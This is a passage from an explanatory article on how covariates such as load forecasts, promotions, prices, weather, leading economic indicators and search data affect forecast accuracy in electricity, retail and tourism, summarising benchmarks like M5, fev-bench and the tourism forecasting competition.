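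| France | Load, total generation | 4.65 → 4.56 | 4.74 → 3.81 |
| Belgium | French load and generation | 7.20 → 7.19 | 6.84 → 5.95 |
| Germany | Load, wind plus solar | 5.74 → 4.36 | 5.31 → 3.31 |

Covariates helped most in Germany, where they lowered the autoregression's error by 24% and the neural network's by 38%. Germany also had the most frequent zero and negative prices of the five markets, which Olivares and colleagues attribute largely to renewable power. The large gain in Germany fits the auction mechanism, since a forecaster can calculate residual load from the two German covariates.

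The autoregression isolates the effect of the covariates better, because NBEATSx also has extra network layers to process them. In Belgium, the autoregression's accuracy barely improved with the covariates, while the neural network's error fell by 13%. Either the French forecasts affect Belgian prices nonlinearly, or part of the improvement comes from the extra layers.

### Shifting and shuffling the German forecasts

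Meyer and colleagues tested t0-alpha on the German electricity price task in fev-bench without training it on that market. Giving the model forecasts of load and of wind and solar output reduced its quantile loss by 51%.

They then shifted both covariates, load and renewable output, by up to 64 hours in either direction while leaving the prices in place. The loss rose smoothly with the shift and had roughly doubled at 16 hours, which eliminated nearly all the gain from the covariates. A 16-hour delay moves the midday peak in solar output to 4 a.m., so the model still receives realistic values, but for the wrong hours. Most of the benefit must therefore come from matching each hour's price with the supply and demand expected in that hour.

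In another variation, Meyer and colleagues randomly shuffled the hours of each covariate. They shuffled load and renewable output separately, so the model could not calculate residual load for any hour. The loss was still lower than with no covariates. They attribute this to the information that the shuffled values still carry about the general level of load and generation.

That explanation is probably incomplete. The shuffle mixed the history with the day ahead, so most of the values in tomorrow's slots came from earlier days and carried little information about tomorrow's level. The model may behave differently when it has additional inputs, although covariates unrelated to the target brought Chronos-2 practically no gain in the artificial test by Choi and colleagues described earlier. The result may also depend on that particular shuffle. Some of the 51% may therefore have nothing to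 do with the next day's conditions. Comparing the correctly timed covariates with both shuffled covariates and none would show how much of the gain depends on timing.

### Electricity prices in Texas

A longer evaluation in Texas uses more recent prices but can't isolate the value of covariates. Macrocosm, a company that models the US grid, ran it independently and describes it in Meyer and colleagues' report. At 9 a.m. each day from January 2024 to May 2026, the models forecast the next day's hourly real-time prices in four zones. Their inputs included 21 covariates available at that time, covering load, renewable generation, power plant outages and weather.

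t0-beta had a mean absolute error of $14.46 per MWh, 39% lower than the $23.57 of a baseline that repeated the prices of the latest complete day. Macrocosm did not run t0-beta without covariates, so some of this reduction may come from better use of past prices. TimesFM-2.5 had an error of $16.76 in the same Texas test. It ran without covariates in the Victoria load test, and if it did so in Texas too, a good model that uses only past prices can achieve most of the improvement.

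Even with all these inputs, the two t0 models missed extreme price spikes, and their 80% prediction intervals contained only 74% to 75% of the actual prices. Lower average error brought little extra trading profit. In Macrocosm's simulation, t0-beta earned $14.94 million, about 6% more than the baseline's $14.11 million, but Macrocosm chose the best trading rule for each model after seeing the results.

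## Prices, promotions and events in retail sales

A retailer controls much of what moves its own sales, including prices, promotions, advertising and opening times. Its plans for these are known-future covariates for as far ahead as it has fixed them. Sales records usually show the promotions that ran, not those planned on the day of the forecast. If managers added or cancelled promotions in between, a test on these records is partly ex post, because it uses information that wasn't available when the forecast was made.

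### What a promotion does to sales

Retailers call the immediate rise in sales the promotion uplift. Many models make it proportional:

S = S₀ × (P / P₀)ᵇ

Here S₀ is normal sales at the normal price P₀, P is the promotion price, and b is the price elasticity. With an elasticity of −2.5, a 20% discount raises sales by 75% and a 30% discount raises them by 144%. A leaflet or an end-of-aisle display can raise sales further, so forecasters usually add an indicator for each.

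Part of the uplift from a promotion replaces other sales. Customers who stock up on cheap detergent buy less of it in the following weeks, and some buyers would otherwise have chosen another brand. In *Decomposing the Sales Promotion Bump with Store Data* (2004), van Heerde, Leeflang and Wittink split the uplift by source in four sets of store data. On average, about a third came from other periods, a third from other brands, and a third was additional demand for that kind of product.

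A model without promotion data can treat the extra sales from a promotion as a lasting rise. Suppose a product normally sells 100 units a week. A promotion adds 80 units, and sales fall 20 units below normal the week after. The univariate forecast below uses exponential smoothing, which moves its estimate of normal sales halfway towards each new observation. The other two forecasts use the same method but first remove the known effects of the promotion, then add them back for the weeks when they are expected under the promotion plan.

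| Week | Actual sales | Univariate forecast | With a promotion indicator | With indicators for the promotion and the week after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 2 (promotion) | 180 | 100 | 180 | 180 |
| 3 | 80 | 140 | 100 | 80 |
| 4 | 100 | 110 | 90 | 100 |
| 5 | 100 | 105 | 95 | 100 |
| Mean absolute error | | 31 | 7 | 0 |

The univariate forecast misses the promotion and then stays too high for three weeks. This is worse for a buyer who orders a month ahead, because at the end of week 2 the forecast is 140 units for every future week, although sales will soon return to 100. Adding the promotion indicator removes most of the error, but the model then treats the dip in week 3 as a lasting fall.

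Some models can find the dip from the promotion indicator alone if they account for the order of events. Potapczynski, Selvam and colleagues (2026), in *Time-Aware Prior Fitted Networks for Zero-Shot Forecasting with Exogenous Variables*, built an artificial series in which sales climb before each promotion, peak during it and then drop below normal. TabPFN-TS, which largely ignores the order of observations, predicted only a smaller peak. Their own model, ApolloPFN, reproduced the whole pattern. Forecasters using models like TabPFN-TS, or boosted trees, can add columns for the days until the next promotion and the days since the last one.

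Forecasting a product's sales while a rival product is on promotion requires the rival's price. A shop with thousands of products can't include every price in every model, because estimating so many effects would reduce accuracy more than the extra data improved it. *Demand forecasting with high dimensional data* (Ma, Fildes and Huang, 2016) used a regression that drops most of the candidate covariates. Adding promotion data for other products lowered the forecast error by 12.6% compared with using only the product's own data. About 95% of that gain came from products in the same category, so a forecaster can leave out other categories with little loss of accuracy.

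### Stock-outs, paydays and benefit days

Sales equal demand only while there is stock on the shelf. If a shop normally sells 100 units and customers want 180 during a promotion, but only 150 are in stock, the records show an uplift of 50 instead of 80. Using a model fitted to those records leads the shop to order too little for the next promotion, which then sells out too. Forecasters can treat sold-out days as missing, or as days when demand was at least as high as sales. Both methods need stock records, which public sales datasets often lack.

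Household income also arrives on particular dates. Many people shop more just after payday, and many US states spread food benefits for low-income families, paid through the Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program (SNAP), over ten days of each month. The retailer doesn't control these dates but knows them in advance. A univariate model with a weekly cycle can't reproduce their effect, because the weekday on which a given date falls varies from month to month.

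### Paired benchmarks from the 2020 M5 competition

The M5 competition, held from March to June 2020, was the first in the long-running M series to supply covariates. Its data are the daily unit sales, from January 2011 to June 2016, of 3,049 food, household and hobby products in ten Walmart stores in California, Texas and Wisconsin (Makridakis, Spiliotis and Assimakopoulos, 2020, *The M5 Accuracy competition*). Teams forecast the last 28 days for every product in every store, and the organizers also scored the sums of these forecasts by product, department, category, store and state.

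The covariates were the weekly price of each product in each store, a calendar of events such as the Super Bowl and Orthodox Easter, and the days on which each state allowed SNAP purchases. The price file also covered the weeks to be forecast, so teams could use future prices. Potapczynski and colleagues likewise treat future prices as known. That is reasonable for a 28-day forecast but less so for the 52-week and 24-month forecasts they also test, because few retailers fix the price of every product two years in advance.

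The organizers ran two univariate methods, exponential smoothing and ARIMA, with and without two covariates: the number of states allowing SNAP purchases that day and an indicator for any special event. Makridakis and colleagues describe the SNAP days as promotions, but the comparison did not test prices or advertised offers.

The errors below are root mean squared errors, scaled by the typical day-to-day change in each series' history and weighted by revenue.

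| Level of sales | Number of series | Exponential smoothing, without → with | Change | ARIMA, without → with | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total | 1 | 0.470 → 0.350 | −25.5% | 0.615 → 0.374 | −39% |
| Category | 3 | 0.530 → 0.438 | −17% | 0.656 → 0.459 | −30% |
| State | 3 | 0.550 → 0.494 | −10% | 0.673 → 0.514 | −24% |
| Store | 10 | 0.664 → 0.627 | −6% | 0.753 → 0.638 | −15% |
| Department in one store | 70 | 0.801 → 0.779 | −3% | 0.856 → 0.787 | −8% |
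| Product in all stores | 3,049 | 1.029 → 1.026 | −0.2% | 1.027 → 1.019 | −1% |
| Product in one store | 30,490 | 0.915 → 0.917 | +0.2% | 0.910 → 0.912 | +0.2% |
| Average of all 12 levels | 42,840 | 0.720 → 0.679 | −5.7% | 0.796 → 0.691 | −13% |

The average counts every level equally, so the single series of total sales has as much weight as the 30,490 series for products in individual stores together. The 25.5% reduction for total sales was measured on that one series over 28 days. ARIMA gained more from the covariates than exponential smoothing did, largely because its error without them was much higher. With them, the two methods were almost equally accurate.

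### Why the gain disappears for single products

Event data can improve forecasts of total sales more than forecasts for single products, partly because independent random variation tends to cancel out in a total. Suppose 10,000 products each sell one unit a day on average, with independent random variation of standard deviation 1, and an event raises the sales of each by 10%. For one product, a forecast that ignores the event has a mean squared error of 1.01 (0.1² + 1) that day. Accounting for the event lowers this by about 1%, to 1. For total sales, the event adds 1,000 units, while the random variation has a standard deviation of only 100. Accounting for the event lowers the mean squared error by 99%, from 1,010,000 to 10,000. Real products also share shocks that no covariate explains, so the gain for a real total is much smaller.

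The design of the benchmarks is another reason. The organizers used the covariates only to forecast total sales, then divided the total among the products by their shares of sales in the last 28 days of the history. A SNAP day in Texas therefore also raised the forecasts for Wisconsin, and it raised those for board games as much as those for bread. This probably explains why the gain was smaller for states than for categories, although there are three of each. The event indicator was just as crude, since it gave Christmas Day, when Walmart's stores close, the same effect as the Super Bowl.

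Dividing the forecast of total sales among individual products lost as much accuracy as the covariates added. When the organizers instead applied exponential smoothing without covariates to each product in each store and summed the results, the average error was 0.671, slightly lower than the 0.679 with covariates. The version with covariates was more accurate only for total sales, states and categories.

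Results from the winning teams suggest that single products would have remained hard to forecast even with better covariates. The winner, YeonJun Im, used boosted trees with prices, events and SNAP days. Im's average error was 22.4% lower than that of exponential smoothing applied to each product, but only 3% lower for products in single stores. The runner-up, Matthias Anderer, gave boosted trees only calendar and price data, with no past sales, and adjusted their forecasts to match trends that a univariate neural network had predicted for larger groups of products. Anderer's error for products in single stores was 0.907, about the same as exponential smoothing's 0.915. All five winning teams used covariates, but the organizers did not rerun the teams' models without them, so the contribution of prices remains unknown.

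Potapczynski and colleagues found a similar pattern when they mixed random noise into half of the covariates, this time with prices included. For daily state-level sales, the noise raised ApolloPFN's error by 31% for product categories but only 2% for single products. For weekly sales, the increases were 41% and 5%. These increases show how much the model relied on the covariates, but not how much the covariates improved its forecasts, because a noisy covariate can be worse than none.

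Even clean covariates gave ApolloPFN no advantage over good univariate models in forecasting daily sales of single products. Its error at state level was 0.875, compared with 0.825 for Sundial, a foundation model that ignores covariates. For categories, ApolloPFN had the lower error, at 0.500 compared with 0.572 for Sundial. Each figure comes from a single forecast date, so small differences mean little.

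A product's own price may still matter a lot in particular cases. In one example of weekly sales from M5, ApolloPFN predicted a fall in demand when it had no price data, because it repeated an earlier pattern. With price data, its forecast followed the recent rise. Such cases can matter to a buyer even if they are too rare to change the average over thousands of products.

### Rossmann and M5 compared

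In the 2026 test described earlier, covariates lowered t0-alpha's quantile loss by 43% on daily Rossmann sales. On weekly and monthly M5 sales, Meyer and colleagues gave the model eight covariates, including prices, events and SNAP days, and the loss changed by less than 2% in either direction.

Several differences between the datasets probably contribute to this gap:

- **What the series measure.** Each Rossmann series is the total sales of a shop, in which the random variation of thousands of products mostly averages out. The M5 series are sales of single products.
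- **The length of the period.** A promotion that starts on Monday changes the shape of a daily series, but much of that detail disappears in a monthly total. SNAP days show this most clearly. If a state has ten of them every month, their monthly number never changes and can't explain any change in sales.
- **The kind of covariate.** Rossmann's data mark promotions that affect a whole shop, and they also show when the shop is closed. M5 has no indicator for promotions, only prices, and Walmart is known for keeping its prices steady. A covariate that hardly varies can't lower the error much.
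- **The model's training data.** Meyer and colleagues list M5 among the datasets that t0-alpha had already seen in training. The model may therefore have been unusually good at forecasting M5 without covariates, which would leave less to gain.

The tests do not show how much each difference matters. Running the model on Rossmann with opening days but without promotions would show how much the promotion plan helps. Running it on daily M5 sales summed by store would show how much the results depend on forecasting single products.

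Results from Chronos-2 also suggest that covariates often help in retail. Ansari and colleagues tested Chronos-2 on the 17 retail tasks in fev-bench whose covariates change over time. They report that adding covariates improved its forecasts substantially, and that it was clearly more accurate than TabPFN-TS and TiRex. Part of the gain may again come from other series in the same batch.

Ansari and colleagues illustrate this with a forecast of a Rossmann shop's weekly sales over the next quarter. The forecast was nearly flat and very uncertain without covariates, but followed the actual rises and falls closely when the promotion and holiday plans were included. They chose this task because it had the largest gain of the 17, so it shows how much a good promotion plan can improve weekly forecasts, but not what a typical retailer should expect.

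### Weather in shops and online

Weather affects whether people go shopping and what they buy. Rain can keep customers out of a town centre but bring them into a covered mall, and a warm weekend increases sales of charcoal and ice cream. Online shops often gain from bad weather because people who stay at home have more time to browse.

*The Value of Weather Information for E-Commerce Operations* (Steinker, Hoberg and Thonemann, 2017) studied daily sales at a large European online fashion retailer. Adding weather data lowered the sales forecast error by 8.6% to 12.2% on average, and by up to 50.6% on summer weekends, when good weather gives people the most reason to be outdoors. Those weekends are a small part of the year, but forecasting them better helps a warehouse decide how many people should work on Monday.

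*The impact of daily weather on retail sales* (Badorf and Hoberg, 2020) examined 673 physical stores. Weather changed daily sales by up to 23.1% depending on the store's location, and by up to 40.7% depending on the type of goods. These figures are effects on sales, not reductions in forecast error. Weather forecasts did improve sales forecasts up to seven days ahead, but the gain shrank as the horizon grew. Weather data can therefore help a shop plan staff and fresh food for the coming week, but not coat orders placed months ahead.

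### Forecasting sales and choosing a price

A retailer with an accurate sales model may want to choose prices by entering several possible prices and comparing the forecasts. The comparison can be badly misleading if past prices depended on expected demand.

Suppose a florist's sales of a bouquet depend on demand and price as follows.

| | Price of €4 | Price of €6 |
|---|---|---|
| Week of strong demand | 160 | 120 |
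| Week of weak demand | 80 | 40 |

Raising the price from €4 to €6 reduces weekly sales by 40 bouquets, whether demand is strong or weak. But the florist has always charged €6 when demand was strong, as before Valentine's Day, and €4 when it was weak. The sales history therefore contains only two results, 120 bouquets at €6 and 80 at €4. A model fitted to it associates each extra euro with 20 more sales. Its forecasts are perfect as long as the florist keeps pricing this way. If the florist charges €6 in a weak week, the model predicts 120 sales, but only 40 bouquets sell.

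Adding a calendar of strong weeks does not solve the problem, because the price always changed with the calendar and the model can't separate their effects. The florist needs some weeks in which the price did not follow demand. If a coin toss set the price for a while, average sales would be 120 at €4 and 80 at €6, which gives the correct loss of 20 sales per euro of price increase.

The two kinds of question have different notation:

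P(sales | history, price = €6)

P(sales | history, do(price = €6))

The first line is the probability of each level of sales in weeks when the florist would normally charge €6. The second, in the computer scientist Judea Pearl's "do" notation, is the probability if the florist sets the price to €6 regardless of the usual reasons for charging that price. Pan, Selvam and colleagues (2026), in *CovNovBench*, point out that current foundation models with covariates estimate the first. Specialized causal forecasting models try to estimate the second, but they usually need training for each task.

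A sales forecast that relies on managers' past pricing habits is the right one for planning stock. But once managers choose prices by comparing such forecasts, they no longer follow the habits that made the forecasts accurate.

### Covariate values outside the history

Even with an unbiased history, a planned price may lie outside the range of past prices. If a product has always cost between €2 and €3, its sales history gives good evidence about demand at €2.50 but much weaker evidence about demand at €1.50. Two benchmarks published in late 2026 test such extrapolation, though neither includes retail data.

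Ashok, Parmar and colleagues (2026) used simulators of data centres, power grids, road traffic and water networks to produce 100 target series for *WHATIF-BENCH*, then added known effects of one to five covariates. Each history contains 1 to 64 events in which the covariates depart from their normal values and the target responds. The model has to forecast the target during one more event, given the covariate values in advance. In a "Replay" task, these values repeat those of an earlier event. In a "Novel" task with the same history, they go beyond anything in it. Varying the number and length of events, the number of covariates and the history length gave 37,665 tasks.

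The table shows skill scores for some of the models. The baseline here repeats the last observed value, so the scores are not comparable with those on fev-bench.

| Model | All tasks | Replay | Novel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8, a large language model | 72.5% | 84.8% | 50.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, a large language model | 70.0% | 84.3% | 42.6% |
| TS-ICL, a time series foundation model | 61.3% | 80.4% | 23.6% |
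| XGBoost, a boosted-tree program | 42.9% | 65.0% | 6.7% |
| Linear regression | 26.2% | 49.0% | −6.7% |

Every model did much worse on Novel tasks. Boosted trees struggle there because their predictions stay flat beyond the highest value in their training data. A straight line does extrapolate, but many of the simulated effects were curved or changed slope. Ashok and colleagues used very simple versions of both methods, which predicted each value from the covariates at that moment and ignored past values of the target. A carefully built regression would probably do better.

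Novel tasks were even harder when several covariates changed at once. Claude's skill fell from about 75% with one covariate to 19% with five. With five, t0-gamma, a newer relative of t0-alpha, had a skill of 27%. On Replay tasks, the number of covariates made little difference. A forecast is therefore much less reliable when a retailer combines a record discount with a new display and a television campaign than when it only lowers the price.

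On Novel tasks, Claude's skill rose from 24% with the fewest past events to 58% with the most, and Chronos-2's rose from 6% to 35%. However, the language models took about five minutes per series, while most of the foundation models took less than half a second. The language models are therefore practical for a few important pricing decisions but not for the 30,490 series of M5.

Pan and colleagues reached a similar conclusion with different data. Their benchmark has 88,476 series from four sources: simulated tumours under treatment, German river flow, blood pressure in intensive care, and simulated outcomes based on intensive-care records. They compared cases where the future covariates stay within their past range with three kinds of novelty: a number leaves its past range, a patient switches to a treatment that is new to them, or a patient receives treatment for the first time. The retail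 equivalents would be a record low price, a new type of promotion, and a product's first promotion of any kind.

The tests covered six foundation models, including Chronos-2, TabPFN-TS and ApolloPFN, without further training. Novel conditions raised the error in 52 of 54 comparisons. The largest increases came when simulated tumours were treated for the first time, which made the error roughly 24 to 57 times as high as in familiar conditions. In many cases, the models were little better than chance at predicting whether the target would rise or fall. No model was consistently best. Chronos-2 did best on the river tests, and models adapted from tabular data did best on most of the intensive-care tests.

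The failure on first treatments is unsurprising, because a history without any treatment contains no evidence of its effect. Retailers often have other evidence, since a product's first promotion is rarely the first in the shop. They can estimate the uplift from similar products or other branches, as the M5 winners did by training one model on many series. Pan and colleagues similarly suggest giving foundation models other series in which the new treatment has already occurred.

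Both benchmarks probably make choosing prices look easier than it is. Ashok and colleagues set the covariates themselves, and Pan and colleagues chose data in which hidden common causes should have limited influence. In a shop, a record low price may come at the end of a season, when demand is already falling. The model then has to extrapolate from past data where the effects of price and demand were never separate.

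## Economic indicators that run ahead of sales and tourism

A retailer knows its own promotion plan in advance, but not next spring's building activity or household spending. Forecasters who want to account for the economy therefore look for leading indicators, which are series that tend to move before the target does. An indicator x leads sales y by k months if adding its values up to today improves a forecast of sales k months ahead that already uses all past sales. This extends Granger's definition of causality from one step ahead to k months.

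A coincident indicator moves with the target in the same month. Brick and mortar sales, for example, rise and fall together, but this month's brick sales add little to a forecast of next month's mortar sales because this month's mortar sales already reflect the same building activity. Same-month correlation is therefore a poor guide to which series will help, since it can be higher for a coincident indicator than for any leading one. To use a coincident indicator, the forecaster first has to predict it, so Ashley's criterion applies again.

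### How publication delays shorten the lead

Building permits are a natural leading indicator for building materials, because a builder usually gets the permit months before buying roof tiles. Suppose a merchant's monthly tile sales, in thousands of euros, depend on the number of permits six months earlier:

yₜ = 200 + 0.5xₜ₋₆ + eₜ

A forecast h months ahead needs permits from month t + h − 6, which is in the past if h is 6 or less. In general, an indicator that leads by k months does not itself have to be forecast for horizons up to k.

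Statistics offices take time to publish their figures. If the latest figure is d months old, a lead of k months leaves k − d usable months. Suppose permit figures appear six weeks after the end of each month. At the end of June the latest figure is April's, so d is 2 and a six-month lead leaves four usable months. The table omits random variation. In it, permits stood at 1,000 a month for a long time and then fell in April.

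| Month | Permits six months earlier | Actual sales | Univariate forecast made at the end of June | Forecast with the permits published by then |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July to September | 1,000 | 700 | 700 | 700 |
| October | 800 | 600 | 700 | 600 |
| November | 700 | 550 | 700 | 600 |
| December | 700 | 550 | 700 | 600 |

Past sales contain no sign of the fall, so the univariate forecast misses it. The forecast that uses permits is correct for October. For November and December, the forecaster has to guess the May and June permits, and repeating April's figure leaves an error of 50 instead of 150. A merchant who orders tiles four months ahead gets the full benefit of the indicator, while one who orders six months ahead relies partly on that guess.

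Statistics offices also revise their first figures, sometimes by a lot, so a test that uses the latest version of an indicator includes corrections that nobody had on the day of the forecast.

### Thousands of candidates and a few dozen months

Most companies have no indicator as obvious as permits are for roof tiles. *Tactical sales forecasting using a very large set of macroeconomic indicators* (Sagaert, Aghezzaf and colleagues, 2017) examines one such company, a supplier of raw material to the tyre industry. The study had 66 months of sales and 67,851 monthly indicators from FRED, the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis's public database. Because nobody knew how far ahead of sales each indicator might run, the researchers entered every one with delays of 1 to 12 months, which made 814,212 candidates.

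With so many candidates, some will match the sales history by chance, and a forecaster who keeps only the best match will almost certainly keep one of these. If all 814,212 were pure noise, about 700 would still have a correlation with 66 months of sales above 0.4 in absolute value, and about 16 would be above 0.5.

The problem is worse with real economic series because many of them share trends and recessions. The supplier's sales fell steeply only once, at the end of 2008, so any series that happened to turn down some months earlier looks like a leading indicator. With a single downturn in the history, there is hardly any way to check whether it is one.

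Sagaert and colleagues selected indicators with the lasso, a regression that sets most of its coefficients to exactly zero. For a forecast h months ahead, it works as follows:

1. Build a table with one row per month and one column for each indicator at each delay of h months or more. Shorter delays would need figures from the future. Add columns for the months of the year.
2. Rescale every column to the same average and spread, so that an indicator's units don't affect its chances.
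3. Choose the coefficients that minimize

   Σᵢ (yᵢ − β₀ − Σₚ βₚxᵢₚ)² + λ Σₚ |βₚ|

The first part is the squared error over the history. The second is a penalty on the total size of the coefficients, and λ sets its weight. The program chooses λ by cross-validation. It splits the history into ten parts, fits the model to nine, measures the error on the tenth, and repeats this until each part has served as the test.

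The penalty removes weak indicators entirely. If the columns are uncorrelated, the lasso moves every ordinary regression coefficient towards zero by the same amount, λ/(2n) for n months, and stops at zero. If that amount is 0.3, coefficients of 0.8, 0.35 and −0.2 become 0.5, 0.05 and 0.

The lasso keeps a chance match with a coefficient of 0.5 just as easily as a real indicator with the same coefficient. A penalty heavy enough to remove nearly all the chance matches would also remove every real indicator with a weaker link to sales. When two indicators are closely correlated, the lasso tends to keep one and drop the other, so its selection is not a reliable list of what drives sales.

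Reducing the number of candidates beforehand addresses the problem more directly. Sagaert and colleagues interviewed the company's supply chain manager and kept only the indicators that matched the manager's keywords. This left 1,082 indicators, or 12,984 series when each delay is counted separately. Among that many noise series, a correlation stronger than 0.5 would appear by chance about one time in four.

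### Tyre sales up to a year ahead

Sagaert and colleagues forecast four series: the supplier's sales for passenger-car and truck tyres in Europe and in the United States. They forecast 1 to 12 months ahead from each of seven successive months, beginning in July 2012. The table gives average percentage errors, with the horizons grouped in threes. Holt-Winters, the company's existing method, is a form of exponential smoothing that always includes a trend and a seasonal pattern. In the second row, a program chooses whether to include them.

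| Method | Months 1–3 | Months 4–6 | Months 7–9 | Months 10–12 | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Holt-Winters | 12.8 | 16.6 | 20.0 | 25.0 | 18.6 |
| Exponential smoothing, form chosen automatically | 15.1 | 15.3 | 13.4 | 17.5 | 15.3 |
| Lasso, all indicators | 13.5 | 13.8 | 16.1 | 18.9 | 15.6 |
| Lasso, manager's selection | 13.1 | 13.4 | 13.2 | 20.8 | 15.1 |
| Same, with future indicator values known | 12.6 | 12.9 | 12.9 | 16.7 | 13.8 |

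The lasso with the manager's selection had an error 18.8% lower than the company's Holt-Winters method. Almost all of this gain was available without any indicators, since automatically chosen exponential smoothing had an error 17.7% lower than Holt-Winters. The lasso's overall error was only about 1% lower than that of the automatically chosen exponential smoothing.

The lasso's accuracy relative to exponential smoothing varied with the forecast horizon. One month ahead, Holt-Winters was best, with an error of 11.0% compared with the lasso's 13.5%. From two to six months ahead, the lasso's error was about 15% lower than that of the better exponential smoothing method, but from 10 to 12 months ahead it was 18% higher. This pattern makes sense because recent sales are a good guide to next month and few indicators lead by a whole year. At 12 months, only the longest delay remains usable, which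 cuts the candidates from 814,212 to 67,851.

The middle horizons matter most to this company, which must order raw materials four to six months ahead. But these results come from four related series over about 18 months. They also don't show how much the indicators contributed, because Sagaert and colleagues did not run the lasso without them. The design also assumes that each indicator's value for the latest month is known. With a realistic publication delay, the most recent values would be unavailable, and part of the gain would probably disappear.

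The last row of the table is an ex post forecast, which uses the actual future values of the indicators. This lowered the error by a further 8.6%, so even perfect forecasts of the indicators would have helped only moderately.

Simpler ways of choosing indicators did worse than repeating the latest month's sales, which had an average error of 17.2%. A regression on the single indicator most correlated with sales had an average error of 20.3%, and stepwise regression, which adds indicators one at a time from the 20 most correlated, had 21.1%. These results would be expected if many of the strongest correlations were accidental. Lancaster Centre for Forecasting's *Improved tactical sales forecasting for global supply chains* also stresses this danger for short sales histories.

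Some of the indicators that the lasso chose are easy to explain, such as registrations of new passenger cars, which came up for several series with leads of one to four months. Others are less obvious. *Temporal Big Data for Tire Industry Tactical Sales Forecasting*, by Sagaert, Aghezzaf and colleagues, breaks down the selections by type. Government services accounted for 9.6%, transport and vehicles for only 6.4%, and housing, the source of the permits in the tile example, for 0.2%. Some of the less obvious choices may be stand-ins for the state of the economy, and some are probably accidents. The paper reports a 16.1% gain over the company's method, but its lasso figures are the same as those in the "all indicators" row, so it is not an independent test.

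A forecast can also be useful because it avoids very large errors. Sagaert (2018) simulated a manufacturer's inventory and found that leading indicators added value when forecasts were judged by their effect on capacity planning. Scientia's summary of this research describes the resulting forecasts as "not necessarily more accurate but more dependable" over long horizons. For the tyre supplier, the lasso's errors varied less than those of Holt-Winters at long horizons, though Holt-Winters is easy to beat there.

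### Cleaning supplies, soft drinks and wine

Automatic selection seems to do much better in a study of a German maker of cleaning supplies. Döring, Grumbach and Reusch (2024), in *Optimizing Sales Forecasts Through Automated Integration of Market Indicators*, used 48 monthly series from Eurostat, the EU's statistical office, to forecast sales of three products 12 months ahead. They tested each product with two models and two lengths of history, for 12 comparisons in all. Their best method, forward selection, starts with no indicators and repeatedly adds the one that lowers the error most. It lowered the error in all 12 comparisons, by 6% to 84%.

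These gains are almost certainly too large, because Döring and colleagues used the same 12 months to choose the indicators and to score the result. Forward selection through all 48 candidates means trying up to 1,176 combinations, and the best of them will fit one particular year well even if no indicator has a lasting link to sales. Döring and colleagues expected that measuring error outside the training data would prevent overfitting, but it can't when the same error is also used to select the indicators. A fair test would use one year to choose the indicators and the next to score them.

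One of the chosen series counts arrivals at tourist accommodation. Döring and colleagues see such choices as a reason to try unlikely indicators, but chance could explain them at least as well. For one of the two models, they also had to extend each indicator over the test year with a simple linear-regression forecast, so an indicator could hardly have helped predict a turning point in that year.

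The gains mostly disappeared with their other selection methods, which did not search for the lowest test-year error. The lasso selected at least one indicator in ten of the comparisons, and the error fell in four of these and rose in six. Eighteen indicators that the researchers picked by hand lowered the error in only four of 12 comparisons.

In *Profit-oriented sales forecasting*, Van Calster, Van den Bossche and colleagues (2020) compared methods on a wider range of products. Of their 35 monthly series, 20 came from Coca-Cola, covering two product categories in ten countries, and 15 were public series on goods such as beer, wine, cars and petrol. The outside variables covered weather, holidays and the economy, plus prices for Coca-Cola. They forecast one month ahead over the last two years of each series and ranked 26 versions of 17 methods, with a lower average rank being better.

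Seasonal ARIMA without outside variables had the best average rank, 10.45. With them, its rank was 10.81, but the difference was not statistically significant. Among the nine other methods tested both ways, adding the variables improved the rank of three, worsened that of five and left one unchanged. For example, linear regression improved from 13.49 to 12.89, while a method that forecasts from the most similar past months worsened from 13.10 to 15.07.

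Van Calster and colleagues conclude that outside variables are hardly worth the cost of maintaining them if accuracy is the only goal. That is fair for forecasts one month ahead, where the tyre supplier's indicators did not help either. It applies less to forecasts three to six months ahead, where leading indicators have the best chance of helping. Van Calster and colleagues also used general variables, such as unemployment and the consumer price index, partly because they were available.

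### The tourism forecasting competition

Tourism provides the largest body of evidence against economic covariates. Economists have long modelled arrivals using income in the tourists' home country, destination prices relative to those at home and in rival destinations, and exchange rates. Many studies of individual markets did find that these models forecast better than univariate methods.

Athanasopoulos, Hyndman and colleagues (2011) tested this much more broadly in *The tourism forecasting competition*, using 366 monthly, 427 quarterly and 518 yearly series from tourism bodies and earlier academic studies. They compared univariate methods, including ARIMA and exponential smoothing, with models that use explanatory variables, including dynamic regression, vector autoregression and a regression whose coefficients can drift over time. They measured accuracy with the MASE, among other measures,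 and checked how often the outcomes fell inside the prediction intervals.

The univariate methods forecast more accurately than the models with explanatory variables. For monthly and quarterly data, three fully automatic univariate methods did well, and two of them also produced intervals with roughly the right coverage. For yearly data, few methods beat a forecast that repeats the last value.

This result is more credible because it covers hundreds of series. A researcher who studies one destination can try several economic models and report only the one that works, which is much harder across so many series. However, the competition tested the usual economic models of tourism, which mostly rely on conditions at the time of travel. To forecast next year's arrivals, such a model needs forecasts of next year's incomes and exchange rates, and forecasts like these often fail Ashley's criterion.

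Other causes probably contributed to the result. Incomes change slowly, so the trend in past arrivals already reflects most of their effect. School holidays and the weather produce a strong seasonal pattern that a univariate method can learn from the series alone. Yearly series are also short, which makes each additional coefficient hard to estimate accurately.

### Past values and web searches as predictors of tourism

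Two of the competition's organizers later tried to remove the main weakness, the need to predict incomes and exchange rates. *Bagging in Tourism Demand Modeling and Forecasting* (Athanasopoulos, Song and Sun, 2017) forecasts quarterly arrivals in Australia from six countries using only past values of the economic variables.

With several variables and several delays for each, they again had to choose which to include. One common procedure starts with every candidate and repeatedly drops the least statistically significant. It is unstable because the candidates are highly correlated, so a small change in the data can decide which of them stays. To address this, they tested bagging, which creates many artificial histories by resampling the real one, repeats the selection on each, and averages the resulting forecasts. An indicator selected by chance in a few of the histories then has little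 influence on the average.

Bagging made the regressions more accurate in almost all settings, and the study concludes that the usual economic variables were reliable predictors of arrivals up to the third quarter of 2008. Neither finding held after the bank Lehman Brothers collapsed that September. This weakens the case for leading indicators, since companies and tourist boards want them mainly to warn of downturns. The gain from bagging was also measured against the same regressions without bagging, so it does not show how much the economic variables contribute.

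Web search volumes are another early indicator, because people look up flights and hotels before they travel and the data are available within days. In *Predicting the Present with Google Trends* (2012), Hyunyoung Choi and Hal Varian, then both at Google, used search data to predict car sales, unemployment claims, consumer confidence and travel to Hong Kong. Adding relevant search data to simple models tended to make them 5% to 20% more accurate.

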